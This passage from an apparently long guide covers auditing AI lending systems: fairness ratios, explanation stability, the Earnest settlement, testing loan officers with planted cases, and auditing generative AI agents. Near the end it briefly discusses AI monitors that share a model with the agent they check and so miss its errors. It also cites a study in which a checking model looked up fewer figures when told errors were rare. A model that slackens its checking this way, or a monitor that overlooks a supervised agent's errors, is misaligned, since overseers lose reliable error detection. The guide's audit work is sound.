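Many lenders treat an index below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major shift. On that scale, 0.23 is only a moderate shift, although the share of applicants in the lowest band has risen from 25% to 40%. The two cut-offs are conventions with no theoretical basis, and they don't depend on the number of applicants. A credit union with 60 applications a month and ten score bands would get an average index of about 0.15 from chance alone. The example lender, with 10,000 applications and four bands, would get about 0.0003, so it should take even an index of 0.05 seriously.

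The index also doesn't show whether scores have risen or fallen. If the shares were reversed, with 40% in the highest band and 10% in the lowest, the index would still be 0.23. It stays at zero if the same kinds of people apply but more of them default, perhaps because interest rates have risen. The analysts should therefore also watch for early signs of trouble, such as missed first payments, in each score band.

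In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, allows a credit scoring system to use age as a predictor only if the system is statistically sound. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) requires the lender to revalidate such a system often enough to keep it sound. The official commentary suggests measuring delinquency in each score band or analysing population stability, but sets no timetable or cut-off.

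As with model updates, small shifts can add up, so the comparison should always be with the validation data, not the previous month's data.

### Differences in approval rates

Suppose the lender approves 4,200 of its 7,000 applicants from group A in a month, or 60%, and 1,350 of the 3,000 from group B, or 45%. Dividing 45 by 60 gives a ratio of 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold of the **four-fifths convention**, a rule of thumb that American federal agencies adopted for hiring in 1978 and that lenders and their auditors later used. Another 90 approvals in group B would raise the ratio to 0.8 but would not show whether the original decisions were fair.

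The gap is far too large to be chance, but it may have a lawful explanation. Suppose the lender approves 80% of low-risk applicants and 30% of high-risk ones, whichever group they belong to. If 60% of group A and 30% of group B are low-risk, the approval rates are exactly 60% and 45%. The auditor next checks how the lender measured risk. If the measure depends on a postcode that stands in for the group, the problem remains but arises earlier, when the lender measures risk.

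A good ratio doesn't prove that the lender treats both groups fairly, either. If group B's applicants are less risky, equal approval rates could mean that the lender is holding them to a higher standard. The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. Approval rates of 96% and 90% give a good ratio of 0.94, but the refusal rates are 4% and 10%, so the lender refuses group B two and a half times as often. To check prices, the auditor compares what people of similar risk pay in each group.

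**Searching for a less discriminatory model.** Many models can predict default about equally well but refuse different people. Developers can therefore build a few hundred variants by leaving out some inputs or changing the training settings, then measure the accuracy and approval ratio of each.

Suppose the current model has an AUC of 0.780 and a variant without postcodes has 0.778. If the lender used the variant and kept its total approvals the same, it would approve 1,430 people from group B instead of 1,350, and 4,120 from group A instead of 4,200. The ratio would rise to 0.81. Another variant reaches 0.86, but its AUC falls to 0.760. The lender should choose between the variants based on how much accuracy its board agreed in advance to give up.

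When developers test hundreds of variants, one will look good by luck, so they should confirm the best one's results on loans that weren't used in the search. The auditor should also ask to see the rejected variants, because trying only three is not an adequate search.

### Why two kinds of fairness conflict

Critics often demand that a given score mean the same risk in two groups of borrowers, and that the model make mistakes equally often in both. No realistic model can meet both demands when the groups' default rates differ.

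Suppose a model sorts 400 people from each of two groups into a low-risk band, where 5% would default, and a high-risk band, where 25% would. These default rates are the same in both groups, so the model is equally well calibrated for each. The lender refuses everyone in the high-risk band.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 40 (10%) | 60 (15%) |
| Refused | 100 | 200 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 75 | 150 |
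| All who would have repaid | 360 | 340 |
| Share of good borrowers refused | 21% | 44% |

A borrower who would repay is twice as likely to be refused in group B as in group A. Group B has a higher default rate, so a calibrated model has to put more of that group's members in the high-risk band, where three-quarters of people would have repaid. The lender also approves a larger share of defaulters in group A (15 of 40, or 38%) than in group B (10 of 60, or 17%).

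Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved general versions of this result in 2016. The conflict disappears only if the groups default at the same rate or the model predicts perfectly. The lender could equalise the errors by setting a different cut-off for each group, but that would treat people with the same risk differently because of their group, which American law generally forbids. The lender is therefore bound to fail an audit that requires both kinds of equality, so its board has to choose which to put first and record why.

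### What the law requires

**United States.** Until July 2026, Regulation B recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". A practice that harmed a protected group could be unlawful even without intent to discriminate. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it served a legitimate business need that less harmful means couldn't reasonably meet as well. The test was the legal reason to search for alternative models, and it still applied when the monitor examined Upstart.

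The CFPB removed the effects test in a rule it issued on 22 April 2026. The new text states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". Intentional discrimination remains unlawful, as does using a neutral-looking criterion as a stand-in for membership of a protected group if the lender designed or applied it to favour or disadvantage that group.

The CFPB's main argument is that the Act lacks the wording the Supreme Court has relied on to allow effects-based claims, which refers to the consequences of an action. It also argued that the old test could push lenders to take race into account and could discourage AI models that would widen access to credit. Opponents replied that Congress had intended an effects test, and that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The objection about proving intent has force,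 because a model can pick up a stand-in for a protected trait from its data without anyone at the lender wanting it to. That does not settle whether the CFPB has read the Act correctly, which the Supreme Court has never decided.

The rule took effect on 21 July. The fairness-testing firms BLDS and SolasAI are among the plaintiffs challenging it in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). The plaintiffs did not ask the court to block the rule while the case proceeds, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

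An American lender still has good reasons to measure its approval ratio. A large unexplained gap may be the first sign of an intentional stand-in, and some state laws and the federal Fair Housing Act still prohibit unjustified effects. The Act also covers loans to repair or improve a home, so it might protect the customer who borrows to replace a broken boiler. During the rulemaking, lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' groups to check their own compliance, but it declined to address this in the regulation. A lender should therefore take legal advice before it searches for alternatives, and keep the estimates out of the model that decides individual cases.

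**European Union.** EU law still prohibits indirect discrimination by sex and by racial or ethnic origin in access to services, including loans. A neutral practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. If a similarly accurate model had a smaller gap between groups, it would be hard to call the current one necessary. EU law sets no four-fifths threshold. Since December 2012, insurers have also had to charge men and women the same premium for the same new policy.

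The AI Act will also require providers of high-risk systems to examine training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. EU law gives data on ethnic origin special protection, which makes this test harder to run, but the Act allows providers to use such data, under strict conditions, to detect bias.

### Whether refusal letters give the real reasons

American lenders must give refused applicants the specific principal reasons for the decision, a duty the 2026 rule left unchanged. The CFPB warned in a 2022 circular that this duty applies even if the lender's algorithm is too complex to explain easily. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*), but this did not repeal the underlying regulation. In the EU, the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that people subject to automated credit assessments are entitled to an explanation of the procedure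 and principles actually applied to their data.

With a scorecard, the lender can see the reasons for a decision from the points. For more complex models, developers usually estimate the reasons with SHAP or LIME. SHAP takes the difference between an applicant's score and the average score of a comparison group, and divides it among the inputs. LIME scores thousands of slightly altered copies of the application and fits a simple formula to the results.

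Both depend on choices that the applicant never sees. Suppose the electrician earns $38,000. This income counts in his favour when compared with the $36,000 average for all applicants, but against him when compared with the $45,000 average for approved applicants, in which case the letter may list it as a reason.

Recent studies found other kinds of instability:

- On Taiwanese credit card data, SHAP ranked the strongest and weakest inputs consistently across different models, but the rankings of those in the middle varied widely (*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025)). The third or fourth reason in a letter may therefore be less reliable than the first.
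- The type of model matters too. On German credit data, LIME explanations got a stability score of 0.79 for one common type and 0.64 for another in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026), where a higher score means a more stable explanation.
- LIME's results vary with its own random sampling, and SHAP's with the form in which developers enter the data, according to the earlier research that *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reviews. That research also showed that someone can hide a biased model behind harmless-looking explanations from either method. An auditor should therefore not accept a vendor's explanations as evidence that its model is fair.

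A stable explanation can still be wrong, so auditors also have to test whether it matches the model's behaviour. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that accepted tests of this can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test keeps only the stated reason to see whether the model still reaches its decision, and another removes that reason to see whether the decision weakens.

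Suppose the model's support for refusing the electrician is 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Stated reason | Support with only this reason | Support without this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Variable income | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Size of the loan | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Variable income is the better explanation on the first test because it is almost enough to produce the refusal alone. Loan size is better on the second because removing it weakens the refusal much more than removing variable income does. Both results can be right, because another input, such as the months since the last regular salary payment, may carry the same information as variable income. Removing only one of those two inputs would then change little.

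Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the explanation should guide the choice of test. They examined an American bank's proposed procedure for choosing refusal reasons and found that the legal setting justified some of the procedure's choices and left others open. If the lender wants its letters to help people succeed when they reapply, the second test is probably more useful, since the electrician can ask for a smaller loan.

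The auditor can take 100 refusal letters, change the input behind each stated reason to a value typical of approved applicants, and rescore the application. If the score barely moves, the auditor looks for an overlapping input and changes both together. If it still barely moves, the stated reason was probably wrong. The auditor can run the explanation software ten times on each application to see how often the leading reason changes by chance. The auditor should also compare the list of reasons the letters can contain with the list of inputs the model uses.

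### The Earnest settlement

The Massachusetts attorney general's case against Earnest Operations, the student lender, was partly about a missing item on that list. Earnest agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle. The *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the state's allegations, all of which Earnest denied. The company had allegedly run no tests for discrimination. Fairly ordinary checks would probably have found most of the other alleged faults.

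| What the state alleged | Test that could have found it |
|---|---|
| Until September 2017, the refinancing model scored applicants partly on the average default rate at their college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often | Check each input for stand-ins, and compare approvals with and without it |
| Earnest designed a later model, at least in part, to copy earlier refinancing decisions, which the state called arbitrary | Ask what outcome the training data records |
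| Until June 2023, a fixed rule refused every applicant without at least a green card (permanent residence) | Count refusals at every stage |
| Staff chose refusal reasons from a menu that lacked some of the model's inputs, and picked another reason if the real one was missing | Compare the menu with the inputs |
| Company policy required written certification that new lending criteria were fair, but the compliance officer never received one | Ask to see the certificates |

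The green card rule would have been easy to miss even in a careful test of the model, because it removed people before they had submitted a full application. Suppose the example lender had a similar rule that refused 300 of group B's 3,000 applicants and nobody in group A. The model would then process the other 2,700 and approve 1,350 of them, or 50%. Group A's approval rate is 60%, so the ratio would be 0.83, which passes the four-fifths convention. If the auditor counted all 3,000 applicants, group B's approval rate would be 45% and the ratio would be 0.75, which fails. This is another reason for the auditor to start from a complete list of applicants.

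Even after the refusal letters were automated, the state said, the software sometimes failed to produce a specific reason, and an employee had to supply one without being able to see why the model had refused the applicant.

Under the settlement, Earnest must test its models and fixed rules for fairness every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must also be able to check the accuracy of every reason given in its refusal letters. The Massachusetts Attorney General relied partly on the federal Act, and the CFPB's 2026 rule would weaken that part of a similar case today. The rule would leave the claims about false refusal reasons largely unaffected, and the state also alleged breaches of its own consumer protection law.

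## Checking whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

Even a model that passes every statistical test will sometimes recommend refusing someone who should get a loan. The example lender relies on its 20 loan officers to catch these errors in the 2,000 applications a month that the AI refers to them. An auditor therefore has to test the officers as well as the model.

### What the law expects of reviewers

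Article 14 of the EU's AI Act describes what the human overseer of a high-risk system should be able to do. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of **automation bias**, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much
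- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system safely.

The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, so one loan officer can decide a referred case. Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that providers have to enable awareness of automation bias, and that the Act divides responsibility for it unevenly between providers and deployers. An officer who knows about this bias can still rely too much on the system's output when tired.

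An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect someone. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) interpreted this rule in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application.

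The ruling concerned a score that one company passes to another, but similar reasoning might apply inside a single lender. Suppose the example lender's AI recommends refusing 860 of the 2,000 referred applicants, and the officers refuse 829 of those 860 (96%). If the officers barely looked at the files, a court could conclude that the AI had made those decisions. The GDPR would then allow them only if they were necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the applicant's explicit consent. If the lender relied on a contract or consent, it would also have to let applicants obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. An EU lender already needs one of these three grounds for the 8,000 applications that its AI decides alone.

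In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts without properly informing the drivers or providing adequate human review, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber said it would appeal.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes genuine review in more practical terms in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should understand the system, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. This applies to every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. If an auditor reads 299 of the AI's automatic decisions, the rest are still automatic.

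Reviewers may also treat approvals and refusals very differently. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a hiring manager who considers a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low score. At the lender, the auditor should test recommended refusals separately, because a careful review of approvals doesn't help applicants the system recommends refusing, such as the electrician.

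### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested this kind of oversight on lending and hiring professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the test in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

In February 2023, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. To simulate job performance, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In a game simulating a loan, each received 100 tokens, worth €4.30, which an investment turned into 300, and chose how many to return to the lender. On average they returned 108.

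The researchers used these results to train AI models that predicted who would do well. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which made them less accurate. In the lending task, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 84.5%.

That summer, 1,411 professionals, half from banking and half from human resources, each chose between two applicants 12 times. 460 worked alone, 474 saw grades from a fair model and 477 saw grades from a generic model. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed or how much that applicant had repaid. The researchers warned the generic model's group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

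| Advice | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No gender bias | Bias remained |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, despite the warning. This is a problem for any policy that relies on making reviewers aware of bias.

But participants did not always follow either AI's advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always taking its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the participants showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a computer's advice, rather than automation bias. Participants departed from the fair AI's advice partly to favour the kind of applicant they already preferred.

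The experiment can't be used to estimate what share of errors a lender's officers would catch, because participants chose between two strangers for a few euros, while loan officers decide real loans using bank statements. But it does show that the same group of reviewers can adopt an AI's bias and still reject its good advice.

Reviewers did better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of people checking whether court cases met the requirements for a judgment against a defendant who had not responded. Reviewers with an AI assistant caught most of its wrong recommendations but followed some, and its correct advice helped them more than its mistakes hurt them.

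In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the AI's rating was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to 46%. Because results vary this much, a lender has to measure how often its own reviewers catch errors rather than rely on a figure from another study.

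### Whether oversight makes matters worse

Ben Green (2021) argues that human oversight can do harm even when everybody means well. He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. He also found that because the policies seem to provide a safeguard, they legitimise faulty systems and help vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm those systems cause.

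This could happen at the example lender. The vendor could point out that an officer made the final decision, and the lender could blame the officer, who had a few minutes to decide and no clear explanation of the score. The board might have accepted a weaker model because it believed that 20 people were checking it.

Green proposes that a government agency first justify using the algorithm and show empirically that the proposed oversight works, then obtain approval through democratic public review. A private lender has no electorate, but its board can refuse to count the officers as a safeguard until tests show that they catch errors.

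Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, also want to redesign oversight. They recommend giving reviewers guidelines on when to override the AI and data on their own performance and biases, and monitoring the decisions that people and AI reach together. This seems a better answer to Green's criticism than removing the reviewers. The Berlin research institute HIIG found in a case study of lending that human judgement was indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. A loan officer may be the only person who can learn that a broken arm caused the electrician's one bad quarter.

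### What the override rate leaves out

If the officers override the AI 40 times in a month, or in 2% of the referred cases, they could be carefully checking a good model or negligently missing a bad model's errors.

| | Diligent officers, good model | Negligent officers, bad model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 45 | 300 |
| Overrides | 40 | 40 |
| Overrides that corrected an error | 36 | 12 |
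| Overrides that created an error | 4 | 28 |
| Errors left after review | 13 | 316 |

The negligent officers leave the lender with more errors than the AI would have made alone. Setting them a target, such as overriding at least 5% of cases, wouldn't help because they could meet it by picking cases at random.

To tell the two situations apart, the auditor can have someone re-examine all 40 overrides without knowing what the AI recommended or what the officer decided. At 30 minutes a file, this takes 20 hours. It shows how many overrides were right, but not how many errors the officers missed, because those are among the other 1,960 cases. Nine of those cases are wrong (0.5%) in the left-hand column and 288 (15%) in the right-hand column. A random sample of 100 of them would contain, on average, less than one error if the officers were diligent and about 15 if they were negligent.

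"Wrong" here means contrary to the lender's credit policy, given what the officer could have known at the time. Later repayment is a poor guide, since even some good risks default. Sometimes the right answer is disputed. As Laux and Ruschemeier point out, judging whether a decision is biased requires knowing the unbiased outcome, and views about what fairness requires can change. The auditor should put disputed cases in a separate category instead of marking them right or wrong.

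The auditor should also check who benefits from the overrides. Suppose 31 of the 40 overrides turned a recommended refusal into an approval. The AI had recommended refusing 560 people from group A and 300 from group B, and the officers approved 28 from group A (5%) and three from group B (1%). If the officers had treated both groups alike, about 11 of the 31 approvals would have gone to group B, and the chance of three or fewer would be well below 1%. There may be a lawful explanation, but the auditor should read all 31 files and a sample of group B's refusals before accepting one.

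### Time, workload and second opinions

Most software for handling loan files can record when an officer opened a file, which documents they viewed and when they decided. If the median time is 12 minutes for a recommended approval and 50 seconds for a recommended refusal, the officers are probably just confirming the refusals. Long times are much weaker evidence, because an officer can leave a file open over lunch. An experienced officer may also settle a simple case properly in two minutes. The auditor should therefore use the times to choose which files to read, for instance a sample from the fastest tenth of decisions.

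Auditors should check officers' workload by day as well as by month. At 30 minutes a case, an officer's usual five cases take two and a half hours, but 13 would take six and a half. Green has cited tight schedules and large caseloads as reasons oversight fails, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). If officers miss twice as many errors on their busiest days, the lender has a staffing problem that the monthly average would not show.

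**Blind second opinions.** Two officers can judge the same 100 files without seeing the AI's recommendation or each other's answers. Suppose each approves 60 files and they give the same answer on 80. Two people who each approved 60% at random would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If kappa is low, the credit policy may be too vague for anybody to call an override wrong, and the lender should rewrite the policy before it blames the officers. A high kappa is reassuring but doesn't rule out a prejudice that both officers share.

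The same files can show how much the AI's recommendations influence reviewers. Suppose the officers who originally handled the 100 cases saw the recommendations and agreed with the AI on 98, while one of the blind readers agreed with it on only 80. In 18 cases, the original officer agreed with the AI and the blind reader did not. A panel reviews these and finds that the AI was right in 12, so its advice probably prevented mistakes. In the other six, the AI was wrong and the blind reader was right. The study of default judgments counted over-reliance in much the same way. Counting all 18 cases as over-reliance would wrongly include the 12 in which the AI's advice was good.

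### Planting cases with known answers

An auditor can also put a test application with a clearly wrong recommendation among the real ones and check whether the officer overrides it. Unlike the methods above, this doesn't require anyone to work out afterwards which recommendations were wrong. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The ICO's *Human review* lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one way to check that reviewers' input is meaningful.

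Suppose the officers catch 70 of 100 planted errors. Their true catch rate is probably between 60% and 78%. This range is a 95% Wilson interval, which for a catch rate *p* in *n* cases is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96. Here it works out as (0.719 ± 0.092) / 1.038. If the AI makes 100 wrong recommendations among the month's 2,000 referrals, the officers would miss between 22 and 40 of them.

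An officer who rejected every recommendation would catch all 100 planted errors, so the auditor also has to plant sound recommendations. Suppose the officers catch 70 of the month's 100 real errors but wrongly override 4% of the 1,900 sound recommendations. They remove 70 errors and add 76, which leaves the lender with six more errors than it would have had without them. At this catch rate, the officers reduce the number of errors only if they wrongly override fewer than about 3.7% of sound recommendations. The lender may still accept some extra errors if the ones the officers remove, such as wrongful refusals, do more damage than the ones they add.

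The test result also has to be consistent with the number of overrides officers record in real cases. If they caught 70 real errors a month, they would record at least 70 overrides, but this lender's officers record 40. Either the AI is wrong less often than assumed, or the officers are more careful with test cases than with real ones.

The overall rate depends heavily on which errors the auditor plants.

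| Planted error | Cases | Caught | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank income treated as zero | 30 | 28 | 93% |
| Another person's credit record in the file | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| Steady self-employed income treated as unstable | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| **Total** | **100** | **70** | **70%** |

If 80% of the AI's real mistakes involve self-employed income and the other two types account for 10% each, the officers' real catch rate is about 53%. This is outside the calculated range, which accounts only for random variation in the sample. The auditor should base the mix of error types on errors found in earlier audits and report the catch rate for each type separately.

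The test is a poor measure of individual officers. If 100 planted errors are split evenly among 20 officers, each gets five. An officer who catches 70% of errors in the long run has a 16% chance of catching two or fewer of the five, so about three of the 20 would do that badly even if all were equally good. The lender should use the results to improve the process and not discipline anyone over five cases.

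To protect customers, the auditor should never attach a wrong recommendation to a live application. The auditor can invent the test applicants or base them on closed files with the identifying details changed. Each test case needs a hidden marker that stops the software from sending letters, paying out money or searching credit bureau records, and that keeps the case out of the approval statistics and the model's training data. Someone outside the lending department should hold the list of tests and be able to withdraw any of them immediately. A trial run with a single case will show whether the marker works.

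Test cases should be hard to tell from real ones, because officers will soon recognise any that arrive in a batch, use implausible names or have unusually tidy bank statements. Officers may also warn each other, so they should get different cases. Giving each officer one wrong and one sound recommendation a month would produce 100 planted errors in five months. The 40 monthly test cases would take about 20 hours in total, or 2% of the time the officers spend on referred cases.

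Planting all 100 errors in one month would be quicker but misleading, because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for tools missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Expectations affect AI reviewers too. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a model checking financial drafts looked up about seven fewer figures per draft when it was told that the error rate was 3%, when it was really 30%.

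The lender should tell its officers that it runs tests, but not when. Secret testing would damage trust, and some countries require employers to consult staff before monitoring them. After each round, the auditor can ask the officers which cases they suspected were tests. If they identify the tests more often than they would by guessing, the auditor should discard the round and write cases that are harder to spot.

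### Comparing the remedies

If the officers miss too many errors, the lender can change how they work as well as repair or restrict the system.

| Remedy | Best suited to | Main drawback | Likely cost at the example lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Officers who copy the AI | Slower, and leaves officers' own biases in place | 333 hours a month, if it adds 10 minutes a case |
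| Fewer cases | Officers who run out of time | Doesn't help officers who skim anyway | Five more officers to cut the load from 100 cases a month to 80 |
| Training with feedback | Errors that officers don't recognise | Wears off without repetition | 40 hours a month, at two hours per officer |
| Rotating reviewers | Habit and boredom | Loses experience | Time for handovers |
| Real power to refuse | Officers who see errors but let them pass | May also increase wrong overrides | Very little |

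**Judging first** has some experimental support. In a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, people relied less on an AI's wrong advice when the software made them think for themselves, for instance by making their own choice before they saw the AI's. Participants also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The Joint Research Centre's results are a reason for caution, because professionals who worked without AI had their own biases. The lender could apply the method to a random fifth of referred cases, which would take about 67 extra hours a month. It would then have each officer's opinion from before and after seeing the recommendation, and would need fewer blind second opinions.

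Giving the officers fewer cases is probably the wrong remedy for this lender, because five files a day leave them plenty of time unless they have heavy duties elsewhere. Before the lender hires anyone, the auditor should compare the share of the system's errors that officers catch on busy and quiet days.

**Training** has to be specific. The warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment made no apparent difference to how often people followed the biased AI, and experience only partly protected the radiologists. Participants in the follow-up interviews asked for guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. A lender can explain a missed planted case to the reviewer the same day, whereas it waits a year or more to learn whether a borrower defaults.

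The argument for rotation rests more on common sense than on experiments, and moving officers too often would waste what they have learned about unusual incomes. Distributing cases at random has a clearer benefit, because the auditor can fairly compare override rates when every officer gets a similar mix. With an average of two overrides each per month, two or three of the 20 officers will have none in any month by chance, but an officer with none in six months deserves a closer look.

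**Real power to refuse** a recommendation depends on working conditions as well as the job description. The professionals in the interviews saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. If an officer at the lender can accept a recommendation with one click but needs a written justification and a team leader's signature to override it, most officers will soon learn that accepting is easier. The auditor should ask how often team leaders reverse overrides and whether an officer's bonus or ranking depends on speed. The lender can make the effort more equal by also requiring written reasons for a random sample of acceptances.

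The lender could test a remedy by giving it to ten officers and comparing them with the other ten. But to reliably detect a rise in the catch rate from 70% to 85%, it would need about 120 planted errors in each group, which would take a year at one per officer per month. The lender should remove the obstacles to overriding and start giving feedback at once, since both take little effort. It should save the long trial for having officers judge cases before they see the system's output, because doing this for every case would take hundreds of hours a month.

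## Auditing generative AI and AI agents

A credit model gives each applicant one score, which an auditor can compare with what the borrower later did. Generative AI produces text, and two quite different summaries of the same file can both be good. An AI agent plans a task and carries it out in steps, such as looking up an account, changing a payment date and writing to the customer. The auditor has to judge the steps as well as the result, because an agent can reach the right result by reading files it had no reason to open.

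Suppose the example lender starts using a language model to summarise applicants' files for its loan officers and an agent to handle 100 requests a day from existing borrowers. Each request starts a **run** of about 20 steps. About 15 only look up information, and the other five are **actions** that change something, so the agent takes 500 actions a day.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its June 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describes the difficulties with generative AI and agents. Small changes in a request's wording can change a language model's answer significantly. Vendors may change the underlying model without adequate notice. Agents can connect to databases, payment systems and other agents, and their actions may be difficult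 or impossible to reverse. The FSB calls the assessment of agents' performance "a live area of research".

### How errors build up

Even an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will make at least one error in about 18% of 20-step runs, if its errors are independent (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18). At the example lender, that means about 18 requests a day.

| Steps right | Runs of 5 steps with an error | Runs of 20 steps | Runs of 50 steps |
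|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 99% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |

To keep faulty runs below 1%, an agent that takes 20 steps per run can make a mistake on no more than about one step in 2,000.

Real errors are rarely independent. If the agent opens the wrong account at the second step, most of the later steps will be wrong too, so errors are concentrated in fewer runs. With a 1% error rate per step, the share of faulty runs can range from 1%, if every step in a faulty run is wrong, to 20%, if no run has more than one error. The 18% figure is therefore close to the worst case, and the auditor has to read runs to find the true share.

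Some errors also do no harm. An agent may mistype an account number, find that no such account exists and try again. If software catches and corrects half of all errors as they happen, the share of runs with an uncorrected error falls from 18% to about 9.5%. The auditor should count these corrected errors separately from runs that ended badly for the borrower.

### Comparing text with its sources

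The auditor checks a summary by tracing each factual statement to a page in the file. Suppose a typical summary makes 12 such statements and the model gets 2% of them wrong. If the errors are independent, about 22% of summaries contain at least one error. The audit report should give both error rates, because a loan officer reads the whole summary.

An accurate summary can also mislead by leaving out a relevant fact. If it lists the electrician's income for each quarter but omits the note about his broken arm, the officer sees an unexplained drop. The auditor should therefore read the file and write down the five or six facts that ought to affect the decision before opening the summary. An auditor who starts with the summary is likely to miss what it omits.

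Clifford Chance's *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024) notes that Hong Kong's SFC has applied controls to high-risk uses of language models, such as investment advice, since November 2024. A person should check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client, and the firm should test how much the output changes when the prompt is reworded. A&O Shearman's *Hong Kong SFC issues circular on the use of generative AI* advises firms to consider whether they must notify the SFC of such a use, and the SFC encourages them to discuss their plans with it early.

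Some qualities, such as whether a letter is clear, have no right answer to check against. The FSB suggests that subject-matter experts from several disciplines judge them. Two experts should judge the same letters separately, as in the blind second opinions on loan files.

A second AI model can check far more text than people can, and the FSB expects firms will sometimes need AI to monitor agents. Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation*, one of the replies to the FSB's report, warns that such a monitor may share models or data with the system it evaluates. At a 1% error rate, the lender's agent gets 20 of its 2,000 daily steps wrong. A monitor that misses 10% of these errors would miss two a day. If it runs on the same model as the agent and misinterprets the same clauses of the lender's policy, it might miss 60%, or 12 a day. The auditor can measure the monitor's miss rate by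 planting errors, as with the loan officers, and should include mistakes the agent has actually made.

### Repeated runs and vendor updates

If a language model answers a particular question wrongly one time in ten, a single test has a 90% chance of missing the fault. Running the test ten times gives a 65% chance of finding it, and running it 29 times gives a 95% chance.

Repeating cases, however, is a poor substitute for testing a variety of them. If the auditor runs 30 cases ten times each, the ten answers to each case tend to resemble each other. To allow for this, statisticians divide the total number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of repeats and *ρ* measures the resemblance, from 0 for none to 1 for identical answers. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 300 answers provide only as much information as about 55 independent ones. If none contains an error, the auditor can claim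 that the error rate is below about 5%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent answers would support.

The auditor should also vary the wording of requests. The agent should make the same offer to a borrower who writes "Can I pay half this month?" as to one who writes "I'm a bit short until a customer pays me." Writing each of fifty requests in both fluent and broken English would show whether the agent treats borrowers differently because of how they write.

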